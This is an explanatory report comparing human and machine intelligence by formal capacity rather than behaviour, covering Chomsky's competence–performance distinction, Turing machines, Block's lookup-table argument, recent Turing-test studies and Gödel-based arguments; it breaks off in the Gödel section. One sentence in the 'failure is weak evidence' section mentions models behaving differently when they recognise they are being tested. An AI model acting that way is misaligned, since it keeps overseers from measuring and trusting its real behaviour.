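# Telling Human from Artificial Intelligence by Formal Capacity, Not Similar Behaviour

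## What it means to compare minds by capacity instead of behaviour

Human and artificial intelligence can be compared by behaviour, meaning what observers see a person or machine do, including how they answer a test. They can also be compared by capacity, meaning what each can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. The field of artificial intelligence began with behaviour. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, defined its problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, a definition cited in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). The Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, applies the same standard.

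Machines now match human behaviour in much intellectual work. Some philosophers, logicians and biologists reply that human and machine intelligence differ in what each can do in principle, or in how its activity is organised, and that behaviour was never the right thing to compare. This report calls what they have in mind "formal capacity". The phrase doesn't belong to any one author or school, and the people it covers disagree about which capacities matter.

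### The same proof twice

Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma after a month's work, and a language model, the kind of neural network behind present-day chatbots, is given the same lemma and prints the same proof, line for line. Something close to this already happens, and only the exact match is unlikely, since a lemma may have several correct proofs. *First Proof* (2026) published research questions that its authors had already answered for themselves, as a test for AI systems. Models have since proved far more than lemmas. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

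The two copies are equal as proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that goes back to David Hilbert: a proof is a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. (A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules of this sort.) The definition doesn't mention an author, so a program can check the sequence without information about who or what wrote it, and it will pass both copies.

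So if the mathematician's intelligence differs from the model's, the difference must lie in something other than the written proof. Perhaps one of them could prove things that the other never could. Perhaps they reached the last line by different operations. She may have tried small cases until she saw why the lemma held, while the model assembled pieces of similar proofs. Or perhaps she was judging that each line follows, while the model was doing something other than judging, whatever steps it went through. Each possibility needs separate evidence, and the proof itself is only weak evidence for or against any of them.

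### Competence and performance

Most of this literature uses a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". People misspeak, lose track of what they are saying and change plan halfway through a sentence, so a linguist who treated a recording of ordinary talk as the language itself would describe the language incorrectly. Chomsky's theory therefore describes an ideal speaker, unaffected by distraction or limits of memory.

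The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" shows the gap between competence and performance. Hardly anyone follows it at first hearing, but it breaks no rule of English. The students recognised the boy, the boy pointed out the man, and the grammar allows a speaker to put one such clause inside another. Chomsky calls the phrase grammatical, which is a matter of competence, but low in acceptability, which is a matter of performance. The phrase is hard to follow because of the listener's memory, and no sensible rule of grammar would forbid it.

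Two pocket calculators can give the same answers even if only one of them can multiply. Suppose the first has an eight-digit display and someone enters 12,345,679 × 81. The answer, 999,999,999, is one digit too long, so the display shows an error. If the circuit had worked out all nine digits, a wider display would fix the problem, and the limit was one of performance. The second calculator has the same display but only looks up answers in a stored table, which holds the product of every pair of whole numbers up to 9,999. None of these products has more than eight digits, so the two machines give identical answers across that range. They also show the same error for 12,345,679 × 81, but a wider display would not help the second machine, because it cannot multiply. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) makes this distinction for addition. It counts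 a general procedure as competence at adding, even if no human adds that way, but not a giant table of memorised sums.

A well-chosen sample of behaviour is evidence of capacity, even though capacity goes beyond any sample. For example, anyone who enters 12,345,679 × 2, whose answer fits the display, will find out which calculator is which without opening either.

Competence at arithmetic also does not settle whether a machine thinks, which is what people usually want to know. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, observes that a calculator seems to calculate and that calculating seems to be thinking, from which it follows that the calculator thinks. Most people would deny this conclusion, but Hauser finds most of the ways to avoid it unsatisfactory. The standards that exclude the calculator either exclude people as well or require something, such as self-consciousness,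 that nobody can verify in anyone else.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) applied Chomsky's distinction to machines. Researchers who see a machine make a bizarre mistake tend to infer that it differs deeply from human minds, and Firestone thinks they should adopt some of the caution used in studying infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that their clumsy hands had hidden what they knew. Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax.

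Firestone calls comparisons that make such allowances "species-fair", and he reports both outcomes for machines that classify images. One network confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which no human would do unprompted. But the network could answer only from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone restricted people in the same way, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance. In another study, Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different, which is trivial for people, and all nine did little better than guessing. Sharper eyesight could not explain the human advantage, and both sides had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone considers this difference deep, and it is for networks of that design, trained in that way. But nine failures are not enough to show a difference in kind,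 meaning one that no increase in speed, memory or training would remove.

Judging by behaviour can also lead us to overestimate a machine. A person who can do one sophisticated thing can usually do many others, but *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports his warning that we can't infer the same about machines.

### What a machine can compute, and how

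The idea of competence draws on the mathematics of the 1930s. Chomsky wrote that only research on the foundations of mathematics had made clear how a finite set of rules could yield infinitely many sentences. In 1936 Alan Turing, working in that field, described an imaginary machine to define exactly what it is to compute something. The machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and symbol, a finite table of instructions fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A function is computable if some such table yields its value for every input. One such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other machine whose table is written on its tape, and Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, notes that this is what makes a computer programmable.

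There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is deciding whether any given program will ever stop on any given input. Suppose a program H could always decide this. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if that program would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction. So H cannot exist, and a faster computer would not help.

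According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a step-by-step procedure, given enough paper and time. The thesis is also named after the logician Alonzo Church because his definition of a computable function, though quite unlike Turing's, picks out the same functions. Nobody can prove the thesis, since "step-by-step procedure" is an everyday notion with no exact definition, but every serious attempt to define it exactly has led to the same class of functions. The claim that everything a mind does consists of following such procedures is not part of the thesis and is much more contested.

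No laptop is strictly a Turing machine, because none has an endless tape. LibreTexts' *Componentiality, Computability, and Cognition* explains that the idealisation is still natural because a finite device can have an infinite variety of potential behaviour if its rules can apply again to their own results. Treating a laptop as a Turing machine describes its competence and treats its finite memory as a limit on performance, just as Chomsky does with the speaker.

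Computability concerns which questions a system can answer, not how it answers them. To describe how, cognitive scientists often use three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level describes what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level describes its representations and the steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. Two calculators that both multiply are alike at the computational level, but their algorithms or circuits may differ. Marr regarded Chomsky's grammar as a theory at the computational level, which fits Chomsky's earlier insistence that a grammar does not describe how a speaker puts a sentence together.

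Müller uses a slightly different set for computers: the physical machine, the algorithm, and the content, or what the computation is about. A row of switches in the state 1010110 may stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey. The switches alone don't determine which, and much of the dispute over whether machines understand anything comes from this.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. During training, software runs the network on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then add a stage called post-training. For the models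 that work best on mathematics, this usually includes practice on worked examples and rewards for answers that a program can verify. The finished model produces text, including proofs, one token at a time. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Each pass through the network involves a limited amount of calculation. Millière and Rathkopf report theoretical work showing that transformers, the standard model design, cannot solve many problems that take a sequence of steps if they must answer in a single pass. Letting them write out intermediate steps extends what they can compute. The same model with the same weights may therefore fail a test when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can work at length, much as a student may be able to do a sum on paper but not in her head. It therefore matters whether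 the working space counts as part of the system, because a transformer with ample working space can solve a different class of problems from one limited to a single pass.

Test conditions matter as much for language models as for babies. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, in sentences much like the ones Chomsky used. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human subjects had been given.

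Millière and Rathkopf redefine competence as a system's "computational capacity to meet that normative standard under ideal conditions", where the standard is whatever counts as success at the task. They avoid the word "knowledge" because it may seem to prejudge whether a machine can be competent. The weak point of their definition is the word "ideal". Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" in a scrambled alphabet, saw the scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools, and that counting is not part of analogy. Repeating the test would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the competence includes. Comparisons can also misjudge the human side, an error the philosopher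 Cameron Buckner has named "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains it as scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

### Three senses of "formal"

A formal capacity is one defined by something other than a sample of outputs. Writers define such capacities in at least three ways, and "formal" means something different in each.

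In the mathematical sense, capacity means the classes of problems that a given type of system can compute or can learn from examples. Hanna (2024) uses this sense in *The Myth of AI* when he argues against "formal mechanism", the doctrine that human reason reduces to Turing-computable algorithms. Arguments that Gödel's theorem places minds above computers also rely on it, as do theorems about what brains and neural networks can compute and learn.

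In the structural sense, the form of a process is the pattern of operations that produces its output. A calculator that works out each product differs structurally from one that looks it up in a table, even when both give the right answers. People make a claim about structure when they say that human thought recombines familiar parts into new wholes, or that it reasons about causes where a machine tracks correlations. The complaint that a program handles symbols by their shape alone, without understanding what they mean, is also about structure.

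The remaining sense is much older. For Aristotle, the form of a thing is what makes it the kind of thing it is, and for Kant, the form of a judgment is the way it unites several representations in one consciousness. An actor who says "I promise" on stage may make exactly the same sounds as a bridegroom, but he is performing a different kind of act and promises nothing. The Vatican note follows this tradition in treating intelligence as a faculty of the whole person and saying that understanding "shapes and permeates all aspects of human activity". Philosophers who tie thinking to judgment and self-consciousness use this sense, and biologists who tie thinking to the organisation of living things come close to it.

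Claims about formal capacity are easily confused with claims about the kind of activity a system engages in. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) makes both. It lists seven marks of general intelligence and says that only reasoning, problem solving and learning "can be properly formalized", which is a mathematical claim. But Jaeger's main argument is about activity: organisms make and maintain themselves and therefore have goals of their own. Each claim needs its own defence, because a machine with enough examples may learn a task that nobody can define exactly, and mastering every definable task would not make a machine alive.

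### "Artificial" and "intelligence"

"Artificial" can mean either man-made or not real. The philosopher John Haugeland illustrated the difference with diamonds. A simulated diamond is an imitation in some other material, whereas a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. Machine intelligence is artificial in the first sense, but it does not follow that it is artificial in the second. Chemists can tell whether a diamond is real because they define diamond as carbon in a particular crystal structure, not by its sparkle. Intelligence has no agreed equivalent, though the various formal capacities are candidates. The diamond comparison also leaves out the possibility of a real mind unlike a human one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no good grounds for ascribing a human-like mind to current systems but leaves open whether an artificial system could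 have some quite non-human form of mentality.

AI researchers mostly use "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean the ability to find effective means to given goals, whatever the goals are. Müller quotes a standard definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". General intelligence is the range of cognitive abilities that humans have, and some authors, including Jaeger, count setting and adjusting one's own goals as part of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is plausible if intelligence is instrumental, but less obviously so if it includes reflecting on one's goals and revising them.

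The thesis matters most for powerful AI, meaning AI that can match or exceed skilled humans across most intellectual work and act on the world through computers. The general claim is that we must know how human and machine intelligence differ before we can judge how dangerous powerful AI is. In *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence*, Farisco, Evers and Salles (2020) call understanding what intelligence means "a prerequisite" for assessing many of the ethical issues that AI raises. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, expects that distinguishing human from artificial intelligence will give a better view of AI's dangers.

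## Why similar behaviour does not settle the question

### Descartes and Turing

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people and gave two tests for telling them from real people. The first was speech. A machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in the right place, but it could never arrange words in new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was range. A machine might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding. Descartes wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every kind of occasion, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for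 one machine to have enough of these arrangements to deal with everything that happens in a life.

Descartes treated behaviour as evidence of understanding, and his argument assumes that no machine could pass his behavioural tests. That assumption now looks weak. The universal machine that Turing described in 1936 can take on a new task with new instructions on its tape and no new parts, and language models now respond to the meaning of nearly anything people type. Someone who agrees with Descartes that machines lack understanding therefore needs another reason, at least where speech is concerned.

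Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with a parlour game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, and he found that absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which of them is the woman while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typed answers hide bodies and voices, so the game tests only intellectual abilities. Many people remember the pass mark as fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing offered those figures as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the criterion for passing.

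Turing expected the objection that a machine might talk well without thinking or feeling anything. He replied that we can't check this for other people either, and that we rely on a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He also recognised that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the imitation game, so losing would not prove that it can't think. He called this a strong objection, but said it need not trouble us if some machine can play the game well.

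### Machines that pass

No program passed a proper version of the Turing test for about seventy-five years, until the language model GPT-4.5 did in a result made public in March 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave each interrogator a split screen and five minutes to exchange messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The interrogator then said which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played up to eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness, giving 1,023 games for analysis. If interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, they should judge the machine to be the person in about half of its games.

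GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B each played under two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included OpenAI's older GPT-4o with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA was a check on the interrogators, who would probably not spot any machine if they could not spot ELIZA.

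| Machine | Games won against undergraduates | Games won against online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a fifteen-minute limit and 205 online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor, GPT-5, won 59% of games with the persona prompt, Llama won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

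A perfect copy of a person would win half the time, so GPT-4.5's 73% win rate reflects something other than perfect imitation. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. GPT-4.5 fitted the idea of a person better than many actual people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

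Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures likeness to humans more than intelligence, since being clever is no longer enough to seem human and can even reveal a machine. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but only 12% of their games included any questions of knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, and when they explained their verdicts they most often mentioned style of language. Not knowing something was among the more reliable signs of a human. Some interrogators who mistook ELIZA for the person explained that an AI would not be so rude.

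Sociologists had reached a similar view of the game before language models could play it. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, mention an earlier experiment in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. Nobody would conclude from this that they were less intelligent than the people they were imitating. On this view, passing shows that a player can talk like a member of a particular group, which takes considerable skill but is not the same as being able to think.

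Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a prediction that a language model would do worse in Finnish than in English, because it would have seen much less Finnish in training, especially colloquial Finnish. They were wrong. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, judges correctly identified the human 17 times, mistook the machine for the human 16 times and were undecided three times. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest ability to tell the two apart, so it is weaker evidence than the American studies. Judges who relied on language, especially slang and loose grammar, were wrong more often than right.

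The Finnish experiment also bears on whether the persona prompt supplies the model with human skill. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen did not write a persona themselves. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players had received, asked it to write a suitable prompt, and used the result with one added rule about the length of answers. So the newer model could work out enough about how to appear human, at least for that game.

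### A machine that only looks things up

An expert with a whole day to ask questions might still be able to distinguish these models from humans. But the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that would pass any test of a given length. He used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to defend what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it.

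1. A typed conversation of limited length is a string of characters from a finite keyboard, so there are only finitely many possible conversations.
2. People with unlimited patience could go through all of them and keep the ones in which the second speaker talks sensibly.
3. A machine could store the conversations that they kept. After each message from the judge, it would find one that begins exactly as the present conversation has begun, and print the next line.
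4. This machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed. Up to the time limit, everything it did and everything it would have done would be just what one expects of an intelligent person.
5. The machine has no intelligence. The people who compiled the list did all the thinking, and the machine finds their answers much as a jukebox finds a record.

Two systems can therefore be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour even though only one of them is intelligent. This result is stronger than the one from the two calculators. The calculator with a stored table could be identified by asking for a product outside the table, but Block's machine has an entry for everything a judge could type.

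The table would be very large. Suppose that the judge sends four messages, which is typical of the five-minute games in San Diego, and that each is 50 characters long, using only the 26 letters and the space. (Shorter messages can end in spaces.) There are 27⁵⁰ possible first messages, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. The machine needs only one reply to each, so its own replies do not multiply the number of entries. But after any reply the judge can again type any of 27⁵⁰ messages, and by the fourth message there are

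(27⁵⁰)⁴ = 27²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸⁶

different sequences to provide for. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Even without gibberish, the table would be enormous. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, because each letter is easy to guess from the ones before it. At that rate there are about 2²⁰⁰ ordinary English sequences of this length, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, more than the number of atoms in a thousand suns. The shorter table could also give only a stock reply to a judge who hit keys at random, and in San Diego the interrogators who did such things were among the most accurate.

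So nobody will ever build this machine, and some of Block's critics have thought that this was a sufficient reply. Whether it is depends on what behaviour is supposed to prove. A single conceivable exception refutes the claim that intelligence is just the ability to behave in certain ways, however large that exception would have to be. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this argument, calling the size of the table "true but beside the point", in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

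If the claim is only that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, the size of the system matters a great deal. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which fit on an ordinary hard disk. That leaves no room for a table of conversations, so the model must have some way of producing suitable replies to messages that nobody listed beforehand. This rules out the lookup table, the clearest example of good behaviour without intelligence. The model may still rely on a large collection of shallow shortcuts, and behaviour alone may not reveal whether it does, although some theorems do show that success across a wide enough range implies particular inner structure. Descartes' reasoning was similar, since he too relied on the impossibility of fitting a separate provision for every occasion into one machine.

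Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The lookup table shows that an unintelligent system with good outputs is conceivable, but it gives no reason to think that any particular system of manageable size is one.

Another objection, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, Block has failed to describe two systems that behave alike. To seriously weaken Block's argument, the objection needs a difference in behaviour that a lack of up-to-date information cannot explain. A table finished last year has no entry that depends on this morning's news, so a judge might expose the machine by asking about it, but a prisoner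 without a newspaper could not answer either and would be no less intelligent for it.

Marr's levels of description offer a more modest way to put Block's point. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* observes that a machine may reach human-like judgments through representations quite unlike those humans use. Tests that compare answers can easily miss this difference, which matters for many purposes, such as predicting how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

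### Judging machines as we judge people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that language models already have general intelligence. They informally define this as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strength within each. People are the standard example, while a pocket calculator doesn't qualify. They point out that we credit other people with understanding because of their "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as quoted by Daily Nous, without looking inside their heads, and they ask why machines should face a stricter rule. In their view, no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates across tests.

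The four grade this evidence at three levels, according to Johnson's account for their university. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. In February 2026, the four judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis later that year belongs at the superhuman level.

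Much of their case is that machines should not have to meet requirements that people also fail to meet. They point out that people have false memories, just as machines make things up, and that no one person can do everything, so a machine need not either. Children learn from far fewer examples than language models do, but they argue that this does not affect the resulting ability, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also compare models, which do nothing until someone asks them, to the oracle at Delphi.

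The chess example correctly separates how long someone took to learn a skill from how good they are at it. But intelligence is also supposed to include learning itself, so the difference between how children and models learn does matter. The oracle example works only if finding answers is enough for general intelligence. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them, in which case no oracle would have it. The oracle example relies on the instrumental sense of "intelligence", while Conner uses a wider sense that includes setting one's own goals, and examples will not settle which sense to prefer.

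Another commenter there, Daniel Story, noticed a tension. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse those who think it involves bodily skill of bias in favour of humans. They could reply that moving about is not a cognitive task, but then they would have to say what makes a task cognitive. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The longer phrase is an industry term with its own range of meanings, so evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

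### What we know about where an answer came from

Maudlin agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but denies that we do so from behaviour alone. He thinks we start from our own case and credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to think they are doing something like what we do. If a student answers a hard question, it matters whether the student has a phone. Shoppers can rightly trust their eyes to recognise fruit at a glance, but they would have to be more careful in a place where many people made convincing imitations. Taking into account that engineers built a system to produce human-like text is no more biased than the shoppers' caution. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

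This is surely right as a point about evidence. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least useful for spotting the machine. They suggest this is because the training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces. A model's moving account of the wind is therefore poor evidence that it has felt the wind. But knowing where a system came from does not weaken all the evidence equally. No model's training text contained a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, so copying cannot explain how a model found one.

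Maudlin's standard is also hard to apply. He asks for processes "appropriately similar" to our own, but admits that we don't know how our own work. Until someone says which similarities are appropriate, we can't tell whether a language model has them, and the alien might well lack them too.

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, objects to the definition itself. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that a list of tasks cannot define intelligence. If "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence, the definition is circular. It also fails to separate intelligence from imitation, just as "yellowish metal" fails to separate gold from pyrite. A miner who defined gold that way could not use the definition to prove that he had found gold. Skill at mathematics or science follows from intelligence but is not its essence, just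 as water's clarity follows from its chemical composition. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

Chen and colleagues did say that their definition was informal, and people often recognise a thing long before they can define it. Assayers could tell gold from pyrite by its weight and its reaction to acids centuries before anyone knew about atomic numbers. These tests of behaviour worked because gold's hidden structure made it behave that way, so behaviour can be excellent evidence even of an essence. But the assayers had samples that everyone agreed were gold and others, including the most convincing fakes, that everyone agreed were not. Students of intelligence have no such agreed set, because people disagree about the convincing cases.

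Feser has another argument that does not depend on definitions. He compares computers to stage magicians, who use sleight of hand and so only simulate magic, however good the show gets. Computers process symbols by their physical properties and not by their meanings, so he concludes that they only simulate thought, and that better algorithms will only make the simulation more convincing. The comparison is of limited help because we know that sleight of hand isn't magic by understanding both what the magician does and what magic would have to be, and nobody has a comparable understanding of how brains produce thought. Perhaps no process that handles symbols by their physical properties can amount to understanding, but that needs an argument. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known attempt to supply one.

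Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a short letter to *Nature*. Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs, a symmetry Vannacci calls "fictitious". We got the concept of intelligence from people, and we do not yet know how their minds work. Engineers built language models, and we know they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci argues that this is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence or understanding. To establish general intelligence in a machine, Vannacci would want behaviour that the machine's known mechanism could not fully explain.

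The asymmetry is real, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. Developers know what they trained a model to do and what arithmetic it performs, but they know only fragments of the procedures that its weights have come to embody. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors (not the Bergen of the Turing test), says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful". No machine could satisfy Vannacci's demand, because a machine's mechanism accounts for whatever it does. If neuroscientists one day explained everything that people do in terms of neurons, people would fail the same test, and it would be strange to conclude that they had never been intelligent.

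Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that whenever a machine succeeds at a task, critics decide that the task did not need intelligence. Some critics do deserve this complaint. Descartes based his case on what machines would never do. As Johnson reports it, the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots" is that they only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that. But the complaint does not apply to Block, who granted his machine perfect behaviour in 1981, when no program came close to it. It does not apply to Feser either, though his position has a different weakness. If better performance can only ever mean better simulation, no performance could count against his position, and it depends entirely on his argument about symbols.

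### Failure is weak evidence too

Descartes' range test might seem safer than tests that look for success, because it looks for failures. Language models fail at things any child can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Each original had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one of five leading models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

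The Google researchers gave the exam to 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Weaker models fell much further, and the worst scored 80 percentage points lower under the strictest marking than under the most lenient.

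Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent of one another, it will answer correctly four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). A person adding up long columns of figures would show the same pattern. The drop still matters to a company that wants software to read invoices, because a score for single tries makes a model look more dependable than it is. But unreliability is a matter of performance, in Chomsky's sense, and is compatible with full competence.

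Kelly and colleagues ask whether the models lack the ability to answer these questions or have it but use it inconsistently. For the five best models, most of the evidence points to inconsistent use. These models scored 100% under the most generous scoring, which requires only one success among several attempts. That score probably slightly overstates their ability, because a model that guesses the number of mugs will sometimes be right. But luck is unlikely to explain a perfect score across so many families of questions.

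The researchers chose questions that people find easy and that some model had already got wrong. A test built the opposite way, from tasks that trip up people but not machines, could include optical illusions and long multiplications, but people's mistakes on it would be little evidence about whether they can see or multiply. The researchers' sample is good for finding weaknesses, which was its purpose, but it cannot measure the overall range of a system's abilities. Test conditions can also hide abilities. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games with the plain prompt and won most of them with the persona prompt, using the same weights, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

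Whether help corrects a failure is better evidence than the failure itself. The wider display corrected one calculator's errors but not the other's, and extra time to reason provides a similar test for models. Kelly and colleagues found that it removed many of the errors on questions about text and symbols, so the model had the ability but needed more time to use it. It helped far less on questions about pictures, which produced 73% of all the wrong answers. A model that has misread the colours of the neon sign gains little by reasoning about them for longer. Perhaps these models lack some general ability to pick out objects and their properties, as Firestone suspected of the networks that could not tell same shapes from different ones. Or perhaps the part of the model that turns pictures into tokens loses detail before any reasoning starts, in which case improving that part would correct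 the errors without changing how the model reasons.

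## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds exceed computers

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that every possible machine has a failure that more time or better parts cannot fix, and that people do not share it. He relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If Lucas was right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

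### What Gödel proved

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in a slightly stronger form that the logician Barkley Rosser gave it, is this:

*Suppose that a formal system F is consistent, that a machine can list its axioms, and that it is strong enough for simple arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Then there is a sentence in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove.*

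The standard example of such a system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, counting, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Adding the missing sentence as a new axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the theorem applies to the enlarged system too. Euclidean geometry, by contrast, has a complete set of axioms, as Koellner (2018) mentions in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

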